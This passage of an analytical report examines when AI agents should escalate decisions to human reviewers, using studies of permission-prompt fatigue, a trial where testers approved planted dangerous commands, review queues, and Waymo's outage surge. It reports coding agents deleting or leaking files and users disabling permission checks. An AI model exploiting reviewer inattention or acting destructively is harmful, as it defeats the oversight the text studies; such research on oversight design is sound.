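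Some of the declines that Ancker and colleagues found could occur even if clinicians paid just as much attention. Clinicians received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit. If they had time to act on only a fixed number, one more reminder would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, because 3.2 / 4.2 is 0.76. If they rejected every repeat but treated other reminders as before, raising the share of repeats from 26% to 31% would lower acceptance by 7%. Both results are within the study's margins of error. Rejecting a repeat may be correct, for example when the patient has already refused the vaccine.

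The study can't separate fatigue from sensible selection among alerts, because it compared clinicians with one another and the researchers couldn't check by hand which of more than a million alerts were useful. Ancker and colleagues still suggest cutting repeated alerts, which would be worthwhile under either explanation. Labeling alerts by severity may also help. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, while reminders stopped 1%.

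### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Approval rates are even higher for coding agents. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. It concludes that many users approve the prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate is partly justified, though, because most requests are safe. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users who reject 3% could be catching every dangerous request along with some harmless ones, or rejecting only harmless ones. The comparison with plans is similarly unclear, since users may reject a plan just because they want a different approach.

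The 97% approval rate also leaves out prompts that users no longer see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Users presumably switch off the prompts they find most pointless, so the rate might be higher without these settings.

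#### A trial with planted commands

To measure attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic check that Claude Code now uses by default blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

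The check missed 116 commands, and the testers had blocked only 6 of those. Adding a reviewer like them after the check would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who knew the check had already removed most routine requests might do better, but the trial didn't test that.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like habituation or wandering attention, but that explains only part of the failure, because even early on the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have picked up the habit of clicking through in earlier work, or they may not have expected a dangerous command. Either way, fewer prompts per session would not by itself have made them good reviewers.

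These rates may not apply directly to ordinary work. Anthropic makes the product and published the trial to support its decision to make the automatic check the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. If the people who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts, they would have made up more of the testers late in a session, which could explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

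Even so, the testers caught so few such commands that these doubts may not change the practical conclusion. If developers caught them at four times that rate in their own projects, they would still miss nearly half.

#### When bad requests are common

People did much better in an experiment where bad requests were common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, and 7 of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action, and it blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

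In a second group, a model had already approved eight actions that it judged safe. These participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but blocked slightly fewer of the unwanted actions, 53.9%. Reducing the number of prompts may help more over a long working day than in this study, where people spent about two minutes on their decisions. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. More than 80% of each group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome.

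A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions that reached them, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Evidently, people who want to be consulted don't always scrutinize the requests.

### How developers describe their own approvals

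In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 developers answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's trial, where most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Respondents may be more careful at work than the testers were, or they may overestimate how careful they are.

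*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so developers do consider the stakes to some extent.

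Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than others to say they often approved some actions without close review (61% compared with 67%). The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who hadn't, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Learning about accidents probably doesn't make people careless. Heavier reliance on agents may explain why the same developers had heard of problems and approved actions without close review. Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of action unread, including destructive commands.

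#### Reports of lost and leaked files

Careless approval sometimes does damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents destroyed or leaked files or showed weaknesses that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell users enough to decide, and a few cases involved both problems.

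Even an attentive reviewer can't catch a danger that the prompt doesn't show. A request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it permits every command in the script. Rest, variety and fewer interruptions would not make those commands visible to the reviewer.

The reports can't show how often review fails, because people post about disasters and seldom about the deletions they stopped. Most of the reported incidents also had other causes. Zhong and colleagues blamed the model in 168 cases and weaknesses in the surrounding software in 218, so a careful reviewer would have been only one of several possible safeguards.

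### Does oversight wear away the skill it needs?

After a few years, a reviewer may no longer be able to judge a request properly even if they pay attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. An office manager who hasn't chosen a caterer for three years may no longer know what a fair price is.

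The evidence they cite includes reports of lost skills and weaker critical thinking among heavy AI users, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of it concerns people who let AI do their work, not people who answer an agent's questions. Delegating the work could erode the manager's skill even if the agent never asked anything, so the argument may count against delegation as much as against oversight. The right questions might even preserve some skill by giving the manager difficult choices to practice on.

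Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize steps in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. However, Wu and colleagues cite usage records that show some sign of adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent proceed automatically more often, but also interrupted it more often. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which also takes skill.

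Careless approvals can also end up as training data. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, training may favor confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make reviewers even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues say this loop is possible but don't claim to have observed it.

Approving requests without reading them would be a particular problem for the margin rule. Suppose the manager approves 97% of requests this way, and the agent learns the manager's preferences from those approvals. The agent will estimate a 97% chance that the manager wants whatever it proposes. That is far above the office's threshold of 70%, so the agent will stop asking, even though the approvals contain almost no information about what the manager wants.

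### Which rule causes which problem

None of these studies compared a margin rule with a stakes rule, so the link between the rules and the ways review fails is partly guesswork. But reviewers get quite different questions under the two rules.

When a calibrated agent asks under the office's margin rule, the manager should disagree with its favorite 30% to 50% of the time, often enough that the rare-target effect shouldn't arise. But most of the answers matter very little. After forty questions about meeting rooms and brands of tea, the manager may learn that nothing bad happens whichever option they pick. When the $60,000 supplier contract comes up in the same format, they may answer it in the same two seconds. The main risks here are habituation and a justified belief that the questions don't matter.

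Under the stakes rule, the questions look important but the agent is usually right. If one payroll in a hundred contains an error, the manager will approve correct payrolls for about eight years, on average, before a wrong one arrives. This creates the conditions for the rare-target effect, and the manager also learns that reading the payroll is a waste of time. Improving the agent makes the reviewer less useful. In the model above, when dangerous requests fall from 10 to 1 in 1,000, the reviewer catches 0.2 of them instead of about five. The office is still safer overall, because 0.8 get through instead of about five, but nearly all the remaining protection comes from the agent.

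An "or" rule sends both kinds of question to the same manager. The manager learns to answer quickly from handling the questions about meeting rooms, and may do the same when the agent asks about the database.

The two rules also differ in how easily an operator can tell that the manager has stopped reading. Under the margin rule, if the manager accepts the agent's favorite in 95% of near-ties, something is wrong, because a calibrated agent would be right in at most 70% of them. The manager may not mind which option wins or may have stopped reading, and in both cases the questions achieve little. Under the stakes rule, a manager who reads every payroll and one who reads none would both approve about 99% of them, so the operator can't tell from the approval rate whether the manager is reading.

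## How should the two rules share a limited number of human reviews?

A review budget is the number of escalations that the available reviewers can examine carefully in a given time. Neither rule accounts for it. Each rule has a fixed threshold and sends every case that crosses it to a person, whether there are ten such cases that day or a thousand.

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day. The preference margin is weak in 8% of them, the stakes are high in 2%, and the two are independent. That gives 800 decisions with weak margins, 200 with high stakes, and 16 with both (2% of 800). If the agents escalate when either condition holds, reviewers get 800 + 200 − 16 = 984 questions a day. If they escalate only when both hold, reviewers get 16. At five minutes a question, reviewing takes 82 hours a day in the first case and 80 minutes in the second. Both workloads follow from how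 often the conditions occur, rather than from a decision about how much time to spend on review.

"Either" is a good design if people examine the 984th question as carefully as the first, but the research on reviewers suggests they are unlikely to. "Both" lets 184 of the 200 high-stakes decisions, including deleting the unused database, go ahead without review, so it is a good design if agents are nearly always right when they are confident.

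The assumption that margins and stakes are independent may be wrong, since unusual decisions could easily be both important and hard to predict. If every high-stakes decision also had a weak margin, "either" would send 800 cases and "both" would send 200. If none did, "either" would send 1,000 and "both" would send none. An operator can therefore predict the load from "either" fairly well without knowing how margins and stakes are related, but "both" might not send any cases.

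### Raising the required confidence with the stakes

A designer can replace the two separate tests with Chow's rule, which requires more confidence as the stakes rise. If asking a human costs $5 and an error would cost $5,000, the agent needs 99.9% confidence to act alone. Under the same rule, it stops asking about low-stakes choices such as tea and meeting rooms.

This design relies heavily on calibration. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports that, for eight models tested on one content moderation dataset, the average gap between a model's stated probability and the actual results ranged from 3.4 to 18.9 percentage points. These averages don't show how far off the scores near 100% were, but a 99.9% threshold leaves room for an error of only a tenth of a point. A company that swapped one of these models for another and kept its thresholds could escalate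 quite different cases.

The number of questions also has no limit. If each of the 200 high-stakes decisions puts $50,000 at risk, the agents need 99.99% confidence to act alone, and they will probably ask about nearly all of them. A company with time for 100 reviews would then have too many from these decisions alone.

### Ranking by expected loss

A company can instead start from the budget. It multiplies each decision's chance of error by the damage an error would do, sorts the decisions by the result, and reviews them from the top until time runs out. For the four office decisions, pricing the grumbling about a meeting room at $1, the list is:

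| Decision | Chance of error | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 0.45 | $60,000 | $27,000 |
| Database | 0.05 | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Printer paper | 0.05 | $40 | $2 |
| Meeting room | 0.45 | $1 | $0.45 |

With time for two questions, the manager gets the supplier and the database, which are the two that anyone would pick by hand.

The ranking and the rising threshold are closely related. Chow's condition for asking can be rewritten as

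(1 − p) × L > A

where the left side is the expected loss that the ranking sorts by. Suppose the company has 100 reviews a day and the hundredth case on the list has an expected loss of $40. The ranking then escalates the same cases as Chow's rule would with a question priced at $40. Five minutes of somebody's time still costs only $5, but each question now also takes a place that another question could have had.

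Calibration also matters when the company ranks decisions by expected loss, because it multiplies the chance of error by the damage, and a miscalibrated agent can then put decisions in the wrong order. The earlier finding that recalibrating an agent leaves the order unchanged applies when the agent ranks by confidence alone. For example, an agent might make one decision at 90% confidence with $1,000 at risk, and another at 99% with $8,000 at risk. Their expected losses are $100 and $80. If the agent is actually right 85% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and 95% of the time when it reports 99%, the losses are $150 and $400, and the order reverses. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) makes a similar point about social media platforms, which have to compare scores from several classifiers to send the most harmful posts to people.

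Ranking the day's decisions also means waiting until they are all in, and many can't wait until evening. The company could instead use yesterday's cut-off of $40 as today's threshold and adjust it as the queue grows or shrinks.

#### Errors that a reviewer can fix

A large expected loss doesn't guarantee that a review will help, which was the reason for calculating the value of an answer earlier. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, apply this to a queue of answers that a language model has already written. They score each answer by

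risk × fixability × impact / review time

where fixability means how directly a reviewer could correct the error from the available evidence. A wrong figure that appears correctly in a cited table scores 1. An overstated claim about how widely a finding applies scores 0.09, because the evidence may show that it goes too far without showing what it should say.

One experiment used a test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full score both used almost every review on a wrong answer. But the risk ranking picked about 43 errors that a reviewer could fix from the evidence, while the full score picked about 102.

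Despite this improvement, the full score left all the overstated claims unreviewed, and it left more harm than the risk ranking did when errors were weighted by severity. Park and colleagues also set the fixability and impact of each error type themselves, so the test shows how such a queue performs if those figures are right.

I would weight fixability differently for an agent that waits for permission, because a manager who can't repair a bad plan can still refuse it. Park and colleagues give credit only for repairs, not refusals. For a decision like whether to delete a database, the relevant figure is the chance that the reviewer notices something wrong.

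When reviews vary in length, it makes sense to rank them by the expected loss they prevent per minute, but this can select the wrong review when little time is left. Suppose one hour of review time remains. A ten-minute review would prevent $1,500 of expected loss, and a one-hour review would prevent $6,000. The short review prevents more per minute, but doing it first leaves too little time for the long one.

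### How many harmful decisions each design stops

This example assumes that ten of the 10,000 decisions described earlier would do harm. The other figures are also assumed, except the two catch rates, which come from the early and late parts of Anthropic's trial with planted commands. If "either" sends nine of the ten to reviewers who are tired and catch 5%, they stop 0.45 harmful decisions a day. If a ranked list of 100 contains only six of the ten, but fresher reviewers catch 17%, they stop 1.02, more than twice as many.

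Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Design | Harmful decisions shown to people | Share caught | Stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either trigger, 984 cases | 9 | 5% | 0.45 |
| Ranked list, 100 cases | 6 | 17% | 1.02 |
| Ranked list with a poor ranking | 1 | 17% | 0.17 |
| Either trigger with enough fresh reviewers | 9 | 17% | 1.53 |

The ranking has to catch at least three of the ten harmful decisions to do better than "either", and it does much worse if it catches only one. Catching three is plausible when the agent knows roughly what its actions could damage, but much less plausible when the agent is confident in the harmful decisions and also underestimates their stakes.

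The ranking's advantage in this example also comes entirely from fatigue. If people who review 984 cases still caught more than about 11%, "either" would stop more harmful requests. A company could try to reach that rate by hiring more reviewers. The low catch rate in the trial applied after 50 or more prompts, so 20 people with about 49 cases each might stay reasonably alert. One person reviewing the ranking's 100 cases would also tire. If that person caught 17% of harmful requests in the first half and 5% in the second, and the six harmful requests were spread evenly, the ranking would stop 0.66 a day. Reviewing the highest-ranked cases first would help, since more of the harmful ones should come early.

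Another reason to expect a higher catch rate on the shorter list is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Harmful cases make up 6% of the shorter list (six in 100) and 0.9% of the longer one (nine in 984).

The catch rate also affects whether the company should pay for more reviews. The next case below the cut-off has an expected loss of about $40. A reviewer who catches 17% of errors prevents $6.80 of that for $5 of time, which is barely worthwhile. One who catches 5% prevents only $2, less than the review costs. Even in the best row of the table, more than eight of the ten harmful decisions get through.

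### A short list that always needs approval

The remaining design reserves some reviews for a few named actions, such as deleting live data or paying a new bank account, and gives the rest to the highest-ranked of the other actions. This protects against the ranking's worst failure, in which a dangerous deletion ends up at the bottom because the agent wrongly believes it is harmless.

This assumes that people can name the dangerous actions in advance and that those actions are rare. A list covering all 200 high-stakes decisions would need twice the 100 available reviews, so the list has to be much narrower than "anything important".

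Suppose the company reserves 20 of its 100 reviews for listed actions. This is worthwhile if those reviews surface more harm than the last 20 places on the ranking would have. If the listed actions include two harmful decisions that the ranking would have missed, and shortening the ranking from 100 to 80 loses one of its six, people see seven harmful decisions. At the 17% rate, they stop 1.19 a day, up from 1.02. With the poor ranking, which surfaced only one harmful decision, adding the two from the list means people stop 0.51 a day, slightly more than the 0.45 from "either". The list therefore protects against bad estimates while taking little away from the ranking.

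If a language model decided what belongs on the list, the list would probably fill with harmless cases. Serdar and Mertayak tested models on workplace actions and found that they correctly judged 98.5% of cases based on well-known incidents, but only 63.8% of similar-looking companion cases in which evidence cleared the action. A company could screen out many of these harmless cases by having ordinary software check for clearance, such as a signed approval, before an action takes one of the 20 places.

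### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Hospitals have tried sorting warnings for years. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, examined 71,350 alerts from two academic medical centers whose prescribing software used the same service to check for interactions. Only one center displayed alerts differently depending on severity.

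| | Sorted by severity | Unsorted |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Compliance with the most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Compliance with the moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure is weak evidence about attention, because the sorted system used hard stops, which block the order, for the most severe alerts. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence. But Paterno and colleagues compared logs from two hospitals rather than running a trial, so differences between the hospitals' doctors or patients could explain some of the gap.

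Later results are less encouraging. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) followed a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore for five months before and after it switched off all but the severe interaction alerts. Among orders that triggered a single alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, but staff still accepted only 3.9% of them, up from 2.1%.

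That rise may not mean that staff paid more attention. Before the change, the hospital's records didn't separate severe alerts from intermediate ones. If there were also 4,461 severe alerts then, and staff accepted 3.9% of them, that would be 175 of the 398 interaction alerts they accepted. The other 223 would have come from 14,756 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. Removing the intermediate alerts would then raise the average to 3.9% even if nobody changed their behavior. The hospital had also hoped that staff would take more notice of its other warnings, but acceptance of alerts about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

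The total number of accepted interaction alerts fell by more than half. The study didn't measure patient outcomes, so we don't know whether this harmed anyone. A company that shortens its review queue should track both the share of reviews that catch a problem and the total number of problems caught, since the share can rise while the total falls.

Labeling an alert severe doesn't guarantee attention either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. Most of those overrides may have been reasonable, since pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two blood thinners produced almost half of the alerts, so correcting the rule for that combination could have nearly halved the total.

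Someone therefore has to keep revising the severity levels. In *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015), a panel of experts reviewed one medical center's 201 most frequent alerts and lowered the severity of 99 of them. Hospitals don't share one severity scale, and *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* still calls for a universal way of classifying severity. An office that writes its own list of dangerous actions will have the same problem, probably without a panel of experts to help.

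### Ranked queues at Meta

Social media companies have far more decisions than people to review them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

Meta, which owns Facebook, says it uses three main factors to decide which posts its reviewers see first: how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break the rules. Before Meta adopted this ranking, reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless or minor. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) adds that the software may remove a post automatically when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and sends less certain cases to people.

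This resembles a ranking by expected loss more than a margin rule. A post usually stays up until somebody reviews it, so the expected loss from not reviewing it is the chance that it breaks the rules times the harm it would do. If two posts would do equal harm, one with an 80% chance of breaking the rules should be reviewed before one with a 50% chance, even though the second is closer to a tie.

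A case that never reaches the top of the queue may never get a review. CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, summarizes one such case from the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions. In February 2023, a user reported a post three times. The post was nearly two years old and had about 20,000 views. Nobody reviewed the reports within 48 hours, so the system closed them automatically and the post stayed up. After the Board took the case, Meta decided that the post did break its rules on bullying and harassment. One case can't show how often this happens, but it can happen in any queue with a cut-off and a time limit.

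Cases below the cut-off also can't be used to improve the system, because nobody records whether they were harmful. A company might add a few random checks, but these are poor at finding rare harm. In the example with 10,000 decisions, the ranked list leaves out 9,900, of which four are harmful. Five random checks a day would include a harmful case about once every 500 days, and the reviewer would still have to notice it. Random checks are more useful for measuring calibration on everyday mistakes.

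Lykouris and Weng deal with this by giving priority to cases whose answers would most improve later decisions, with no more than one of them in the queue at a time. Their main proposal, though, is to let the threshold depend on the queue. A post goes to reviewers when

β × r × ℓ > Q

where r is the expected loss per unit of time if nobody reviews the post, ℓ is how long people will go on seeing it, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β sets how heavily losses count against delays. If β is 0.1, a post with an expected total loss of 50 gets in only when fewer than five similar posts are waiting, and one with a loss of 500 gets in when fewer than 50 are.

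They prove that if the software decides everything, or if people do, the average loss can exceed the loss under ideal use of the reviewers by an amount that grows in proportion to how long posts stay visible. Under their rule, this excess grows only with the square root of that time, so it roughly doubles when posts stay visible four times as long. The proof allows for changing numbers of posts and reviewers, but it assumes that every human review is correct.

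### When every case becomes doubtful at once

A review budget set for ordinary days can look safer than it is if it assumes that weak margins occur independently. If each of 10,000 daily decisions had an independent 8% chance of a weak margin, the daily number of weak margins would usually be between about 750 and 850, and a team that could review 900 would exceed its limit roughly once in 20 years. But the decisions aren't independent if something that affects all of them can change.

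On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing with the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above usual, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service about 55 minutes later.

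The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. Waymo says that heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of these stops, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. City officials said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Most cars didn't get stuck. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) counts more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that its cars crossed successfully that day, and says that asking for confirmation had worked well in smaller power cuts. That rule failed when many cars became unsure for the same reason. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

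Outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity Waymo had. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. But Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of the seven self-driving vehicle companies a US senator questioned disclosed how often remote staff have to help.

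The surge also delayed more urgent calls. Waymo blamed the surge for slow answers on the hotline for firefighters and other emergency crews, according to a summary of a city hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Staff reserved for that hotline would have served the same purpose as the 20 reviews reserved for listed actions.

Waymo's remedy was to let one human decision replace hundreds of identical requests. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there don't need to send a request at each light. This decision is high-stakes, because a wrong instruction would affect every car in the region.

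#### What a surge does to each design

Suppose an update to the accounting software changes how it labels suppliers, and the share of decisions with weak margins jumps from 8% to 40%. The "either" design now sends reviewers 4,120 cases, and the "both" design sends them 80. A confidence threshold that rises with the stakes also sends more cases, though how many depends on the sums involved. All three designs at least make the problem visible, because reviewers suddenly have more to do.

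The ranked list still sends 100 cases, so the reviewers' workload looks normal while thousands of doubtful decisions go ahead without them. The operator should watch the expected loss at the cut-off. If the hundredth case normally has an expected loss of $40 but today's has $400, the review budget no longer covers the cases it was meant to cover, and someone should find out what changed.

In the meantime, the agents need something safe to do with the cases that nobody can review. An invoice can usually wait a day, but a car at an intersection can't. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the important question is whether a car waiting for help keeps driving safely or reaches a safe condition, rather than simply pausing. After Waymo cars added to gridlock again on July 4, 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked California for statewide standards. According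 to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor wants companies to prove that their vehicles can cope with large incidents and to provide a working manual override.

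## What should the human be asked, and what can replace asking?

Sending the right case to a reviewer does little good if the agent then asks the wrong question. Suppose the catering contract and the database deletion both reach the office manager as a box with an "approve" button. Clicking it doesn't tell the agent what it needs to know in either case. For the contract, the agent needs to know which caterer the company wants. For the deletion, it needs to know whether anything still reads from the database, since nearly anyone would want to stop paying for an unused one.

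### Who to ask, and what

When a preference margin is weak, the agent should ask the person whose preference it is which option they want. High stakes call for someone with authority over whatever the action could damage, who can say whether the action is permitted and whether it will do what the agent expects. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly distinguishes pausing because an action is high-stakes or irreversible from pausing to resolve an ambiguity or set priorities. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, classifies asking which account or document to use as clarification, and authorizing, blocking or taking over an action as control.

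The agent needs to ask both kinds of question about the contract, probably of two different people. The staff who eat the lunches know whether they want the spicier menu, but they can't commit the company to $60,000. The finance director, who may never eat there, can approve the spending. The agent should ask the staff first, because the director needs a particular contract to approve.

The person with the authority to approve deleting the database may not know whether anything still uses it. If we again assume a 5% chance that a tax job still reads from it, and the manager has a 20% chance of knowing about such a job and the accountant a 95% chance, asking the manager prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.20 × $200,000, or $2,000, while asking the accountant prevents $9,500. Lin and colleagues warn against asking users for facts they may not know, which takes up their time and leaves the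 agent as unsure as before. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, each approval request goes to people the company has named for that tool. The company would have to name the accountant for every database deletion, because an agent that thinks nobody uses this database has no reason to choose the accountant on its own.

The two questions also need different information. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for scientific agents, gives every question a list of choices, a recommendation and the facts behind that recommendation. A recommendation helps when the agent has checked something that the person hasn't. In a near-tie, the agent has little reason to recommend one choice over another, and people may follow its recommendation anyway, as many did when they saw a model's wrong guess about an animal photograph. For permission requests, Salerno and colleagues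 suggest showing whether and how the user can roll the action back.

### Keeping the decision or giving it up

In clarification, as Lin and colleagues describe it, the agent asks for information that resolves an ambiguity but keeps control of the decision, whereas in deferral somebody else decides. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as deferral. The agent stops and continues only after a higher authority has answered.

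An agent that asks "Which menu do people like better?" is seeking clarification if it then weighs the answer against the price and signs a contract itself. If it asks "Shall I sign this contract?", it is deferring the decision to the human. The agent can still make a different mistake after a clarification, so its next action should have to pass the stakes rule like any other.

An agent can choose a clarifying question by how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants. Suppose four menus are equally likely to be the favorite, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If two have meat and two are vegetarian, asking "meat or vegetarian?" removes 1 bit. Asking "is it the mushroom menu?" removes only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is probably no, which leaves three menus. But this measure ignores stakes, so a question about napkin colors can score as high as one about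 nut allergies.

People also seem to check an agent's work less closely after it has asked them something. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three plans each person received broke a stated requirement. In one scenario, the user needed the lock installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether they would install it themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks.

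| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the flawed plans when the flaw was in a part the questions had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Their stated trust in the assistant was no higher. Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, since their plans matched their preferences and the other group's matched only by chance. The study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a better plan. Either way, an agent that has asked the manager which caterer to hire shouldn't count the answer as a check on the contract.

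### Replacing questions about near-ties

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists asking clarifying questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" as a fault. An agent can deal with a near-tie in several other ways.

It can look for the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy person. Each agent can search old records, ask, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Let r be the chance that the answer is in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

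r·α·(1 − α)^k / (1 − r + r·(1 − α)^k)

If r is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure and 8% after three, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

In this model the agent can keep working while a question waits for an answer, and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds first, so an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking early. The best question to answer next depends on all the others waiting, so no ranking that scores each task separately is always optimal. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for this dependence lowered the total burden of delays, searches and questions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct.

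The agent can also choose and let people change the choice. If somebody can move a meeting to the other room in a minute, a wrong booking costs a dollar, so a $5 question isn't worth asking. For slightly larger choices, the agent can announce a default: "I'll order the usual menu at three unless you tell me otherwise." *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) includes this in a short question that an agent can ask mid-task, with typed options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. The agent shouldn't record silence as a preference, because the manager may not have seen the message.

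If the choices can wait, the agent can ask about them together. Suppose that four of the five minutes a question takes are spent switching away from other work and back. Twelve separate questions take an hour, but a batch of twelve takes 16 minutes, or about $1.33 per question. At a perfect tie, a question is then worth asking once the spread in value exceeds about $3.30, instead of $12.50. Batching therefore makes more near-ties worth asking about, though the choice of tea still isn't.

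None of these suits a near-tie like the office closure, where a lot depends on the answer.

### Replacing questions about dangerous actions

When the stakes are high, anything that replaces asking a human has to reduce the possible damage or make it visible. A dry run lists what an action would do without doing it. This helps when an agent has misread its target, because a user who expected four files will be alarmed to see 400. A dry run wouldn't protect the database, because it would list the tables to be deleted but not the tax job that reads them.

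An undo period would help more. Suppose the company copies the database to cheap storage before deleting it, and restoring it costs $500 in labor. With the agent's 5% doubt, the expected loss falls from $10,000 to $25. That is below the $40 cut-off in the ranked queue described earlier, so the reviewer can spend the time on another case. But the tax job runs once a year, so a trash folder that empties after 30 days would be useless. The company has to keep the copy for more than a year, and somebody has to notice when the job fails.

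Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action:

- the system saved the complete earlier state
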